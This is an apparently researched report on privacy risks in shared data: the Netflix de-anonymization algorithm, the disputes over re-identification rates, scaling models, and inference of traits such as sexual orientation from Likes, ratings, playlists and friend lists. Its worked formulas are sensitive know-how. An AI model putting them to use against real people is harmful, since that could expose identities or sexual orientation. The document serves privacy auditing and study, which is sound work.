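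The weight w makes rare films count for more. A film with 50 raters has a weight of 1 ÷ ln 50, or about 0.26, and a film with 100,000 raters has about 0.09. A candidate who is one star and 14 days off on the rare film still gains 0.29, more than the 0.17 for a perfect match on the popular one. Newcombe's weights for linking birth and marriage records would give the rare film an even greater advantage. Only about one subscriber in 9,600 has rated it, so a match would add about 13 bits, compared with 2 bits for the popular film.

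Some record always comes top, even if the target isn't in the file. The algorithm therefore accepts the best record only if it stands well clear of the runner-up:

(best score − second-best score) ÷ σ > 1.5

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and the researchers call the left-hand side the eccentricity. Suppose σ is 0.2 and the best score is 1.6. If the runner-up has 1.5, the eccentricity is 0.5 and the algorithm returns no match. If the runner-up has 1.0, the eccentricity is 3 and the algorithm accepts the record. A higher threshold prevents more false matches but also rejects more true ones.

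### How many facts an observer needs

Narayanan and Shmatikov's first theorem concerns a simpler algorithm, which keeps every record that fits all the known facts and discards the rest. Suppose the file has N records and the observer knows m randomly chosen entries from the target's record, each correct to within a small tolerance ε. If

m ≥ (ln N − ln ε) ÷ (−ln(1 − δ))

then, with probability at least 1 − ε, every record that the observer keeps has a similarity of more than 1 − ε − δ to the target's.

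The proof bounds the chance that a wrong record survives. A record is a false match if its similarity to the target's is 1 − ε − δ or less. Such a record agrees with the target on less than a fraction 1 − δ of the target's films, so the chance that it agrees on all m randomly chosen films is less than (1 − δ)^m. The file contains fewer than N false matches, so the chance that any survives is below N(1 − δ)^m. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for m gives the formula. The target's own record always survives, so the observer always has at least one record left.

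One step in the reasoning holds if similarity is measured over the target's films only, but the published measure divides by the number of films that either person rated. Under that measure, someone who gave the same ratings as the target and also rated a thousand other films would fit every known fact and still count as a false match.

For the Netflix file, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.5:

m ≥ (13.08 + 3.00) ÷ 0.693 ≈ 23.2

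The observer therefore needs 24 facts. Each fact removes at least half of the false matches on average, so 24 facts leave about 480,189 ÷ 2²⁴ ≈ 0.03 false matches, which is under the 0.05 allowed. An observer who would accept a shortlist could stop at 16 facts, which leave about seven wrong candidates on average.

Real ratings require even fewer than 24 facts, because the calculation allows every other subscriber to agree with the target on almost half of the target's films, and in sparse data hardly anyone does. If the others agree on at most a tenth, each fact removes nine in ten of the remaining candidates, and seven facts are enough. If they agree on at most a hundredth, four are enough. Sparsity also strengthens the conclusion, because when no other record closely resembles the target's, a surviving record must be the target's own. The general theorem guarantees only a record that is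 somewhat like it.

The simple algorithm discards the right record if a single fact is badly wrong, so the researchers used the weighted score on the real data. Datta, Sharma and Sinha later analysed a variant of the Netflix algorithm in *Provable De-anonymization of Large Datasets with Sparse Dimensions* and proved which properties of a database and of the observer's knowledge make such attacks work.

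### What the Netflix experiments found

The researchers picked records from the file, took a few ratings from each, added errors to them, and checked whether the algorithm could find the original record.

| What the observer knows | Records singled out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| Two ratings, with dates to within 3 days | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the top 500, two of them possibly wrong, without dates | 84% |

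The other 32% of subscribers in the second row were still at risk, because two dated ratings greatly narrow the list of candidates. An observer needs about 19 bits of information to pick one record from the file. After the observer learns two dated ratings, only about 3 of those bits are still missing, which is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely candidates. In some tests, knowing roughly how many films someone had rated, even with a 50% error, more than doubled the chance of success. Without dates, two ratings were no longer enough to identify a record.

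All these percentages assume that the observer already knows the facts. The researchers took those facts from the file itself, so the results show how much knowledge is enough to identify a record, but not how often anyone would have it. A colleague who chats about films at work might easily know six or eight of someone's ratings, including a few for obscure films, but a stranger working through all 480,189 records would know nothing about most of the people in them.

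Netflix had published the records of only about a tenth of its subscribers, so the researchers also had to test whether the algorithm could tell when a person's record was missing. They gave it facts from a random record, ran it, deleted that record from the file and ran it again. With enough facts, it usually found the record the first time and reported no match the second time. Any audit of a partial release should include the second run, because a method that always names somebody can score perfectly on the first.

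The researchers then tried real outside information, the public ratings of around 50 users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a film review site. They kept the number small because the site's terms restricted automated collection. The algorithm matched two of these users to Netflix records, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15. One match relied mainly on the ratings and the other mainly on the dates. For nearly all the other users, the eccentricity was 2 or less.

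Nobody confirmed with the two users that the records were theirs. The evidence is the size of the gap, which would be very hard to explain as coincidence. However, the scores need not follow a bell curve, so "28 standard deviations" can't be converted into an exact error rate. Wired's *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't* (2007) pointed out that the researchers had de-anonymized only sampled subscribers who had also rated films on IMDb, not the whole file.

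One of the two records contained ratings of films about politics, religion and gay life that the user had not rated in public. In the preprint, the researchers also guessed at the user's politics and even body size. The more careful conference version warns against drawing conclusions from film preferences alone, since interpreting a record is much less reliable than finding it.

A smaller check had better ground truth because some of the researchers' acquaintances supplied their own rating histories from the Netflix website. The researchers found two of these people in the published file. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed for one of them and 5 of 229 for the other.

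### Why k-anonymity fails on ratings

The standard protection for tables of demographic data is k-anonymity, which Sweeney developed after her work on voter lists. The publisher decides which columns an observer might know, then blurs or deletes values in those columns until every combination that remains appears in at least k records. With k = 5, an observer who knows a person's values in all of those columns cannot narrow the search below five records.

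Making values less precise can work well when there are few columns. *No silver bullet* (Narayanan and Felten, 2014) quotes an estimate that replacing the full date of birth with the month and year cuts the share of people who are unique from 63% to 4.2%. The paper adds that this benefit lasts only as long as observers lack more detailed knowledge of their own.

The method fails at its first step with film ratings, because the publisher can't tell which columns an observer might know. The target could have mentioned any film in conversation. Every column is therefore a possible quasi-identifier, and the same column may also hold a rating that some subscriber wants to keep secret.

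Blurring the data also fails, because even k-anonymity with k = 2 requires every subscriber's row to be identical to at least one other. For most subscribers, the films they share with any other subscriber make up no more than half of all the films the two have rated. Replacing the stars with "liked" and "disliked" would barely help, since for most records the list of films rated reveals as much as the ratings do. The publisher would have to delete a large part of the data, which would ruin it for the contest. Keeping only the popular films would remove the variety in taste that contestants needed to model.

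A further weakness also applies to demographic tables. If all five people in a group have the same illness, the observer learns the target's illness without working out which of the five is the target.

### Netflix's assurance and the cancelled second contest

Netflix assured customers on the contest website that the file held no private information. It said that even someone who knew all their own ratings and dates "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data", because the company had released only a small sample and had altered the data. The experiments undermined both reasons, since the algorithm could usually determine whether a record was in the sample, and Netflix had hardly altered the two acquaintances' histories.

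Narayanan and Shmatikov published a first draft of their de-anonymization paper two weeks after Netflix released the data. In *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), they recall that the company dismissed their claims as "absolutely without merit". In August 2009, Netflix announced a second contest, with a new file that would add demographic data about its customers.

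Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) contacted Netflix about the plan that October. In December a subscriber sued, claiming that the first file could reveal who she was and what she had watched, Gizmodo reported. According to EPIC's *Netflix Cancels Contest over Privacy Concerns* (2010), the suit relied partly on the Video Privacy Protection Act, a 1988 law that restricts the disclosure of people's video rental records. The subscriber also alleged that the release had exposed her sexual orientation, according to SecurityArchitecture's blog post *Concerns over privacy, data anonymity, lead Netflix to abandon contest*.

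Netflix cancelled the second contest on 12 March 2010 to avoid a legal fight, according to AP's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010). The FTC closed its inquiry the same day. In the closing letter, FTC associate director Mithal (2010) wrote that Netflix had promised to talk to FTC staff before releasing any more data, and to release it only to researchers who signed a contract limiting its use. Mithal expressly left open whether Netflix had broken the law.

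None of this helped the subscribers in the first file. Narayanan and Felten point out that a company can patch faulty software, but can't make people who have downloaded a data set replace it with a safer one.

### The dispute over how often re-identification succeeds

Critics of the study focused on its having identified only two people. In 2007 the editor of KDnuggets, a data-mining newsletter, suggested that the method might expose only an "extreme few". In 2014 Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, and Daniel Castro wrote that the researchers had confidently identified two of 480,189 Netflix users, or 0.0004%. Narayanan and Felten replied that the study included an explicit warning against treating the IMDb match as a rate. They argue that a video of someone beating one car's security system shouldn't reassure the owners of the other 999,999 cars that have it.

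The 0.0004% figure has the wrong denominator, because the researchers tried to match only about 50 people. Dividing by 50 gives 4%, but most of those people could not have been matched. Even if all 50 had been Netflix subscribers, a random sample of between a tenth and an eighth of subscribers would have included only five or six of them. Two matches out of five or six would be a high rate, but that is too few people to estimate a rate from.

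El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, make the better objection that identifying one record does not mean the next can be identified, whereas a trick that opens one lock opens every lock of the same design. They compare re-identification to a drug that cures one patient and may do nothing for others. This is a fair criticism of the car analogy, but it has less force against the Netflix simulations, which tested random subscribers and singled out nearly all of them.

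El Emam and Arbuckle also cite their own review of published attacks. They found 14, of which only two were on data protected according to recognised standards, and both had very low success rates. This is good evidence that careful protection works better than careless protection, but weaker evidence about how often attacks succeed overall, since a data broker or a suspicious spouse who identifies a record has no reason to publish the result.

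The two sides once estimated the risk of re-identification in the same data. The Heritage Health Prize, a contest to predict hospital stays, released insurance claims that El Emam's team had protected. His team put the probability of re-identifying a patient at 0.84%. Narayanan, whom the organisers asked to attack the data, did not identify anyone but put the probability at up to 12.5%. The estimates differed because they rested on different assumptions about what an observer would know. El Emam's team assumed that an observer wouldn't know the order of a patient's medical events, such as whether a heart attack came before a broken arm. Narayanan assumed that the observer knew the year of each visit and seven of the patient's diagnosis codes. El Emam and Arbuckle object that most patients couldn't list seven of their own codes.

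Narayanan and Felten conclude that such percentages are meaningless, while El Emam and Arbuckle conclude that nobody can share data responsibly without them. An auditor can still use a percentage if told what kind of observer was assumed, such as a stranger with public sources or a colleague.

The two sides disagree less about data like Netflix's than the tone of their exchange suggests. Cavoukian and Castro accepted that data with very many columns might also need restrictive legal agreements. Narayanan and Felten replied that most interesting data sets are now of that kind. Looking back in 2019, Narayanan and Shmatikov wanted the company to have to prove that nobody could link its data to individuals.

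### Tests that make the attacker find the facts

Success rates drop when researchers have to gather the auxiliary information themselves. The survey *The Long Road to Computational Location Privacy* (2018) describes a researcher who guessed drivers' home addresses from two months of location data, looked them up in a telephone directory, and correctly identified 9 of 172 drivers. In a later comparison of seven leading algorithms, the best identified 20% of people, far below what studies of uniqueness had suggested.

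A much larger test appeared in November 2026. European Union law requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share search data with rival search engines, and the European Commission has specified how Alphabet must anonymise the data first. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), including El Emam, acted as attackers. They picked 98,501 people in six countries who had taken part in events such as conferences and sports competitions, built profiles of them from public sources, and tried to find their searches in a sample of the data. Google staff then checked the suspected matches.

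The team correctly identified 0.094% of its targets, or about 93 people. Each verified match took about three hours and cost €105, not counting Google's checking or the cost of using its Gemini model. The authors say this is too cheap to deter anyone, but they judge the risk of identification insignificant because it is below the 0.47% threshold they had set in advance.

The 0.094% rate is hard to compare with the 99% from Netflix. Narayanan and Shmatikov gave the observer correct facts about people in an almost unaltered file. d'Entremont and colleagues had to find the facts and work with anonymised data, and their rate counts every target, including any whose searches were not in the sample. Their threshold also reflects the contracts and security controls that will bind the companies receiving the data, so their verdict doesn't apply to a file that anyone can download. It also doesn't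 cover people whose names others typed into the search box, because the Commission's measures protect only the searchers.

### What happens in larger populations

High re-identification rates are not just a product of small data sets, although a larger file will contain more people who resemble the target. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, used three months of mobile phone records from a million people, in which each point gave an hour and the nearest antenna. Three random points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million. Four points singled out 98% of the full million.

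To go beyond a million people, they built a statistical model of how people move, which predicts that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. They also proved that this share falls more slowly as the population grows, so extending the current rate of decline in a straight line gives a minimum, which is 22% for four points and 87% for five. *Expanding the attack surface* describes a different attack, on grocery purchases as well as locations, whose accuracy also fell slowly as the data grew.

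El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a data set of about 20 million. Farzanehfar and colleagues traced the low figure to his method, which in effect assumes that each person is either unique or matches exactly one other person. They proved that this method always gives the lowest possible estimate. When they applied it to a sample of 200,000 people from a data set of one million, with two points known about each person, it predicted that 30% would be unique in the full data set, but about 70% were.

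Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, offer a more general way to forecast from a small test. They predict the correctness, κ, which is the share of people whom an observer would identify correctly. When the observer matches on fixed fields such as birth date and postcode, anyone who shares a combination with three others has a one in four chance of being picked correctly. Averaged over everyone, this gives

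κ = number of different combinations ÷ number of people

If four people in a group of ten share one combination and the other six each have a unique one, there are seven combinations, so κ is 70%.

Their curve for how κ falls with population size has two parameters. One is the entropy, the average amount of information in what the observer knows, and the other describes how much of that information comes from a long tail of rare combinations. An auditor fits both to results from small groups. For example, a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 should identify about 21% in a group of 10,000. Extending a straight line through the first two results would give a badly wrong estimate.

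The second parameter also corrects the rule of thumb that 33 bits are enough to single out anyone alive, which holds only if all combinations are equally common. With 40 bits of entropy, an observer could identify 99% of the world's population if the distribution has a thin tail, but only 45% if the tail is heavy.

The tail explains why some methods still work well in large groups and others don't. In groups of 100, a face recognition system performed about as well as methods that use writing style or a phone user's contacts. The researchers forecast that the face system would still identify 62% of 7.53 billion people, while the performance of the other two declines quickly once the group exceeds 100 to 1,000 people.

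Rocher and colleagues checked their forecasts against 476 measured curves. For sparse data such as shopping baskets and installed phone apps, the typical error was 3.6 percentage points for a population ten times larger than the test population, and 10.4 points for one a hundred times larger. For machine-learning methods, which tolerate noisy information, the errors were 10.2 and 18.3 points. A pilot with 10,000 records can therefore give a useful forecast for 100,000, but only a rough one for a million.

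The forecasts assume that the target is in the data, so they leave out the false matches that Narayanan and Shmatikov tested for by deleting records. They also cover only one method of attack and one kind of auxiliary information, and a better-informed observer would do better. Rocher and colleagues warn that a low average does not make a release anonymous, because attackers can pick out the most unusual records. In a data set of 60 million people, 5% correctness would still mean three million correct identifications.

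## Testing whether ratings, Likes and playlists predict a sensitive attribute

Matching tests matter only when records have no names attached. Facebook Likes come with a name, and a film service knows who its customers are. When the person is already identified like this, the auditor needs to know whether ordinary behaviour predicts something that people have not disclosed.

In the standard test, researchers build a table of people and items, compress it, fit a classifier to people whose attribute is known, and score the classifier on other people whose attribute is also known.

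### From a table of Likes to a probability

Like the Netflix matrix, the table has a row for each person and a column for each film, page or song. For Likes, a cell holds 1 if the person liked the page and 0 otherwise. The founding study, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), covered 58,466 people and 55,814 pages. Only about 0.3% of the more than three billion cells in its table held a 1.

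A logistic regression on all 55,814 columns would have far more weights than most attributes had labelled people, so it could easily fit coincidences. Researchers therefore compress the matrix first, using singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix M as a product of three others:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

Each column of V is a component, a list of weights that describes which items the same people tend to like. Σ gives the size of each component, and U gives each person's position on it. The researchers keep only the largest components. A person's score on a component is the sum of its weights for the items the person liked.

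Suppose three people like pages A and B, and two others like pages C and D. SVD finds two components. The first gives A and B a weight of 0.71 each and C and D a weight of 0, and the second does the reverse. The first three people score 1.41 on the first component and 0 on the second, so two numbers per person replace four columns without loss. A newcomer who likes only A scores 0.71 on the first component. What the classifier has learned about people who like B now partly applies to the newcomer, who has never liked B. Real components are much less clear-cut and mix thousands of items.

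SVD doesn't use the labels, so researchers can run it on everyone in the data, including people whose attribute nobody knows. They then fit a logistic regression to the component scores of the labelled people. Suppose it uses one component, with an intercept of −3.2 and a weight of 1.5. For a person who scores 0:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^3.2) ≈ 4%

For a person who scores 2, the sum is −3.2 + 1.5 × 2 = −0.2, so

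p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.2) ≈ 45%

This person probably doesn't have the attribute, but is about eleven times as likely to have it as someone who scores 0. The score of 2 could come from 40 Likes with a component weight of 0.05 each. Each Like would then multiply the odds by only e^(0.05 × 1.5), or 1.08.

Researchers usually finish with ten-fold cross-validation. They divide the labelled people into ten groups, fit the model to nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested it on every group once.

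### What Facebook Likes predicted

Kosinski and colleagues recruited American volunteers through myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered psychological tests. The volunteers had a mean of 170 Likes and a median of 68. The researchers kept 100 components for most attributes and 30 for sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, for which they had fewer labelled people.

| Attribute | Source of the label | Labelled people | AUC |
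|---|---|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian | Profile pictures, judged by eye | 14% African American, 73% Caucasian | 0.95 |
| Gender | Facebook profile | 62% female | 0.93 |
| Sexual orientation, men | "Interested in" field of the profile | 4.3% gay | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | 65% liberal | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | 90% Christian | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation, women | "Interested in" field of the profile | 2.4% gay | 0.75 |
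| Parents separated before the user was 21 | Survey | 44% separated | 0.60 |

The labels vary in quality. The researchers counted users as gay if their profiles listed an interest only in people of the same sex. For politics, the paper describes the labels as "Liberal" and "Conservative" but reports the result for Democrats and Republicans.

The AUC was between 0.65 and 0.73 for relationship status and for use of alcohol, cigarettes and drugs. For attributes measured on a scale, the researchers reported the correlation between predicted and true values, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. For the personality trait Openness, it was 0.43, close to the 0.50 correlation between people's scores when they took the same personality questionnaire twice.

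According to the abstract, the model correctly distinguished gay from heterosexual men "in 88% of cases". This figure is the AUC, so each "case" is a pair of men, one from each group, not a man the model flags. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of heterosexual men would find about 65% of gay men. If 4.3% of men are gay, only about 23% of the flagged men would be gay, though this is still five times that base rate. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions could threaten someone's freedom or life even when they are wrong.

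The paper introduces the subject with Target's pregnancy predictions, a press anecdote, and cites only a book by Duhigg for it. The Likes study is much better evidence that behaviour predicts private facts, because it has known labels and tests its predictions on people left out of training.

### The evidence on sexual orientation

Kosinski and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the users they had labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages, such as "Being Gay" or the marriage-equality group No H8 Campaign. Predictions of who was gay therefore had to be based mostly on Likes for popular pages that were weaker clues, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives".

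The figure also limits how much the obvious pages could have helped. Suppose that 5% of the gay men had liked one, and that the model ranked all of them above every heterosexual man. To reach 0.88 overall, it would still need an AUC on the other gay men of

(0.88 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.87

So deleting explicit pages would protect very few people here. Such pages could matter much more in other data, and an auditor can check by deleting them, refitting the model and comparing the two AUCs. Deciding which items are explicit takes judgment, so the auditor should publish the list of deleted items with the result.

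Few researchers have tried to predict sexual orientation. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies that predicted personal attributes from online traces. Of these, 241 covered gender, 33 political orientation, eight religion and only seven sexual orientation. Two of the seven used Likes, including the study by Kosinski and colleagues. Three used data from other people, such as contacts, and reached an AUC of about 0.80. The other two used location check-ins and photographs from a dating site.

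None of the seven used film ratings or playlists, so a claim that a playlist reveals someone's sexual orientation extends the result for Likes to a different kind of data. The claim may well be right, since Likes include films and musicians, but the AUC could be quite different.

Hinds and Joinson also found the results hard to combine. Researchers used different algorithms and often reported accuracy without recall or a full count of each kind of error. Many didn't list the most useful features, so readers couldn't check whether an obvious item explained the result.

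### Gender from film ratings

Some public datasets of film ratings include users' gender, so researchers can test whether ratings predict it without collecting new personal data, although most people don't keep their gender secret. In *BlurMe*, Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) showed that a film service could infer a user's gender from ratings alone, after learning from a relatively small number of users who had stated theirs. They also tried adding ratings to a profile to hide the user's gender. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019), who reproduced the work, report that the original logistic regression was right for 80.2% of users before any ratings were added.

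In *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked whether common beliefs about men's and women's tastes would improve the inference. They first surveyed 630 people, mostly students and teachers, about 21 genres. Liking action, adventure, comedy, crime, horror and war films predicted that a respondent was a man, while liking animation, drama, family and romance films predicted that a respondent was a woman.

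Of the genres that predicted that someone was a man, action films had the largest effect. With other answers held equal, people who liked action films a lot had 5.4 times the odds of being a man as people who didn't like them at all. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.1 to 14.2, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The odds ratio doesn't measure enjoyment, although Roy and colleagues describe it as men enjoying action films 5.42 times more than women.

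The researchers then turned to two public files, MovieLens 1M and Yahoo!Movie. For each user they counted how often the genres of the rated films fell on the male list and on the female list, and gave the classifier these two totals along with the ratings. The results for logistic regression, with ten-fold cross-validation, were:

| | MovieLens 1M | Yahoo!Movie |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,040 | 7,637 |
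| Average ratings per user | 166 | 27 |
| Accuracy of always guessing "man" | 72% | 71% |
| Accuracy from ratings | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy from ratings and genre totals | 81% | 78% |
| AUC from ratings | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| AUC from ratings and genre totals | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The genre totals helped only a little. On MovieLens, the AUC rose by 0.01 but varied by about 0.015 between the ten folds, so the gain could be noise. The improvement on Yahoo!Movie is more convincing. A small gain makes sense because, with enough ratings, a model can learn that men and women tend to rate different films without genre data.

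Accuracy understates how well ratings predict gender. On MovieLens, the model's 80% accuracy is only eight points better than calling every user a man. But Roy and colleagues also report a precision of 61% and a recall of 75%. Although they define men as the positive class, these two figures can't refer to men, because the model would then have to misclassify more women than the file contains. The figures fit if they refer to women. The model therefore found three-quarters of the women, and 61% of the users it called women were women, compared with 28% of all users.

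Roy and colleagues also found that 74.5% of MovieLens users and 72.5% of Yahoo!Movie users had genre totals that fitted the stereotype for their gender, and they call the data "highly aligned" with stereotypes. Guessing gender from these totals would be more accurate than always guessing "man" by less than three percentage points on MovieLens and less than two on Yahoo!Movie. Individual ratings reveal much more about a user's gender than the stereotype does.

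### How many items each person has

Part of the difference between the two film files probably comes from the number of ratings, since the average MovieLens user rated six times as many films. The files also differ in their films and users, so a cleaner test uses the same people and varies how much of their history the model is given.

Kosinski and colleagues tested how prediction accuracy changed with the number of Likes, using 500 users who had at least 300 Likes each. They gave the model 1, 2 and so on up to 300 of each person's Likes, chosen at random. One Like predicted somewhat better than chance, and each further Like improved accuracy less than the one before. They published these results only for gender, age and Openness, so the study does not show how many Likes it takes to predict sexual orientation or religion. The 500 users also had far more Likes than the median of 68.

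Researchers often exclude people with short histories from these tests. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (2014) used two film-rating datasets and kept only users with at least 20 ratings and films with at least 20 raters. It also used a smaller dataset in which people had rated 50 television shows and stated their gender and whether they were Democrats or Republicans. A minimum of 20 ratings is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but the resulting accuracy doesn't apply to a customer who has rated five films. An auditor should therefore report results separately for people with short, medium and long histories.

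How well ratings predict a private attribute depends on which items are rated as well as how many. A film service can ask new customers to rate the films that best separate two groups. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) presents an attack that does this. Tests on randomly chosen items can therefore underestimate what the service could learn from a few ratings.

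### What playlists predicted, and what they did not

*From Beats to Breaches* studied 739 Spotify users who had shared more than 10,000 playlists, about 14 each. It described each playlist with 111 summary features, such as the average tempo and the popularity of the artists. With so few people and over 200,000 songs, a column for each song would have been nearly empty.

They had labels for 16 attributes but dropped one, whom the user lived with, because hardly anybody was in one of its two categories. The remaining 15 were:

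- age, country, economic status, gender, marital status and occupation
- drinking, smoking, sport and having a paid Spotify account
- the "Big Five" personality traits: Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism.

The paper names sexual orientation, political preference and mental health among an attacker's possible goals, but the experiments tested none of them.

The simpler models classified each playlist separately and averaged the results for each user. The most elaborate model, a graph neural network, linked playlists that shared a song, even across users, so it could also use the playlists of people with similar taste. The researchers kept all of a user's playlists in the same fold so that a model could not match a test playlist to a user in the training data and reuse that user's label.

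They measured success by macro F1. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR ÷ (P + R). Macro F1 averages it over all the possible answers, so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one. A selection of the results:

| Attribute | "Random" baseline | Best simple model | Graph model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Drinking | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Paid account | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
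| Neuroticism | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Openness | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Agreeableness | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Country | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The baseline column makes the models look better than they are. Guessing at random among equally common answers gives a macro F1 of 1 divided by the number of answers, so Openness would need 25 possible answers to get the baseline's 0.04. The baseline scores barely changed from fold to fold, which suggests that the baseline gave everybody the same answer, a strategy that results in a very low macro F1. If each personality trait had three levels, random guessing would score about 0.33, and the best result for Openness and Agreeableness, 0.35, would be close to chance. If smoking and drinking were yes-or-no questions, random guessing would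 score nearly 0.5, and the models reached only about 0.6.

On this reading, playlists gave modest information about smoking, drinking, Extraversion, Conscientiousness and Neuroticism, and little or none about Openness and Agreeableness. The score for country is harder to judge because there are many possible answers, but 0.18 is poor for working out where a particular user lives. These figures don't support the researchers' description of the threat as "alarmingly accurate".

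Simple models did better than the elaborate one on smoking, paid accounts, occupation, Openness and Agreeableness, and the difference for drinking was well within the variation between folds. An auditor with a few hundred labelled people should therefore try a logistic regression first. Weak results from 739 users don't show that playlists are safe, because Spotify has far more users and could learn patterns that a sample this small can't reveal.

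### What the observer already knows

In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019), Matz, Menges and colleagues tested whether a prediction adds anything to facts an observer would already have. They recruited 2,623 American Facebook users through a paid survey panel and asked for their income in 2014. On average, the participants had 822 Likes and had written about 18,000 words in status updates.

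The researchers again built one matrix for the Likes and another for the words and phrases. They computed the SVD components from the much larger myPersonality data set, because 2,623 people were too few to show which of 855,000 different Likes go together. They used linear regression to predict the logarithm of income. The table shows the correlation between predicted and reported values for held-out people.

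| What the observer already knows | That alone | With Likes | With Likes and status updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Age, gender and ethnicity | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| All of these, plus industry and average income in the ZIP code | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Likes doubled the correlation for a stranger who knew only a person's age, gender and ethnicity. They added nothing for an observer who also knew the person's education, industry and ZIP code, such as a bank with a loan application. Status updates still helped that observer.

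Even the best model, which also used a personality test, reached a correlation of only 0.49 and left about 75% of the variation in income unexplained. Matz and colleagues conclude that this accuracy is good enough for targeted advertising. The model could separate a very low income from a very high one, but an employer couldn't use it to determine whether a job candidate earned $70,000 or $75,000.

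Kosinski and colleagues reported only how well Likes predict each attribute by themselves. Likes also predicted gender and age very well, so some of their accuracy for politics or relationship status may come from revealing a user's age and gender. Age could also explain part of the results for sexual orientation, but gender can't, because the researchers scored men and women separately.

An auditor can separate the two effects by fitting the model three times, first to age, gender and whatever else the expected observer knows, then to the behavioural data alone, and finally to both together. The second result measures the risk from a stranger who has only the behavioural data. The difference between the first and third measures what the release would add for someone who already knows the person. If the file will include age and gender, the third result describes the release.

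## Testing what friendships reveal about attributes and identity

Unlike ratings and Likes, a friend list links its owner to other people, who may have disclosed something the owner keeps private. If an observer can see the friends' profiles, the auditor needs to test whether those profiles predict the owner's undisclosed attributes. If the data holder has replaced names with numbers, the auditor also needs to test whether the pattern of friendships identifies people.

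### A worked example with 100 friends

Friend-based prediction relies on homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves. The tendency arises partly because people choose friends who resemble them, and partly because the people they meet at school, at work or in their neighbourhood tend to be similar to them. The observer needs to know how strong the tendency is, but not which cause matters more.

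Suppose that an attribute has a base rate of 4%, and that a person who hasn't disclosed it has 100 friends who have filled in the relevant field of their profiles. Among people with the attribute, an average of 7% of such friends state that they have it too. Among everyone else, the average is 1%. (Both shares can be low if many people with the attribute leave the field blank.) If six of this person's 100 friends state the attribute, and each friend counts as an independent clue, then

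likelihood ratio = (0.07 ÷ 0.01)⁶ × (0.93 ÷ 0.99)⁹⁴ ≈ 330

odds = 330 ÷ 24 ≈ 13.7 to 1

probability = 13.7 ÷ 14.7 ≈ 93%

The six friends alone would multiply the odds by 117,649. Each of the other 94 is very weak evidence against the attribute, but together they divide the odds by more than 350.

| Friends out of 100 who state the attribute | Probability that the person has it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% |
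| 3 | 3% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 6 | 93% |

Having two such friends makes the attribute less likely than the base rate, because a person with the attribute would usually have about seven.

Both the 93% and the 0.4% are too extreme, because friends aren't independent. All six might sing in the same choir, so anyone who joins gains six such friends at once. The other 94 might come mostly from one school where hardly anybody would state the attribute. If the 100 friends provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones in the same proportions, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio shrinks to a fifth of its value. The 93% then falls to about 12%, and the 0.4% rises to about 3%. An auditor can estimate the size of this correction by fitting a classifier to people whose attribute is known.

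### The MIT Facebook study

In 2007, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested what Facebook friendships reveal about sexual orientation. Their paper, *Gaydar*, appeared in *First Monday*, Volume 14, Number 10 (2009). They analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network and took each user's sexual orientation from the "interested in" field. Johnson (2009), in *Project 'Gaydar'*, reports that 1,544 of the men gave their orientation as straight, 33 as gay and 21 as bisexual.

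The students found that the percentage of a man's friends who identified as gay men correlated strongly with his own orientation, and they built a logistic regression classifier. According to the data blog FlowingData, gay men had on average about seven times as many gay friends as straight men did. *‘Too much information’* (Marcus, 2009) gives a range of 3 to 18.3 times for the percentage of friends who were gay men. A range that wide is unsurprising with only 33 gay men in the data.

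The classifier used friendships to correctly identify 83% of the gay men in the test data, but it misclassified 22% of the straight men. If the same error rates applied to all 33 gay and 1,544 straight men, it would flag about 27 men correctly and 340 wrongly. Only about 7% of the flagged men would be gay, compared with 2% of all the men.

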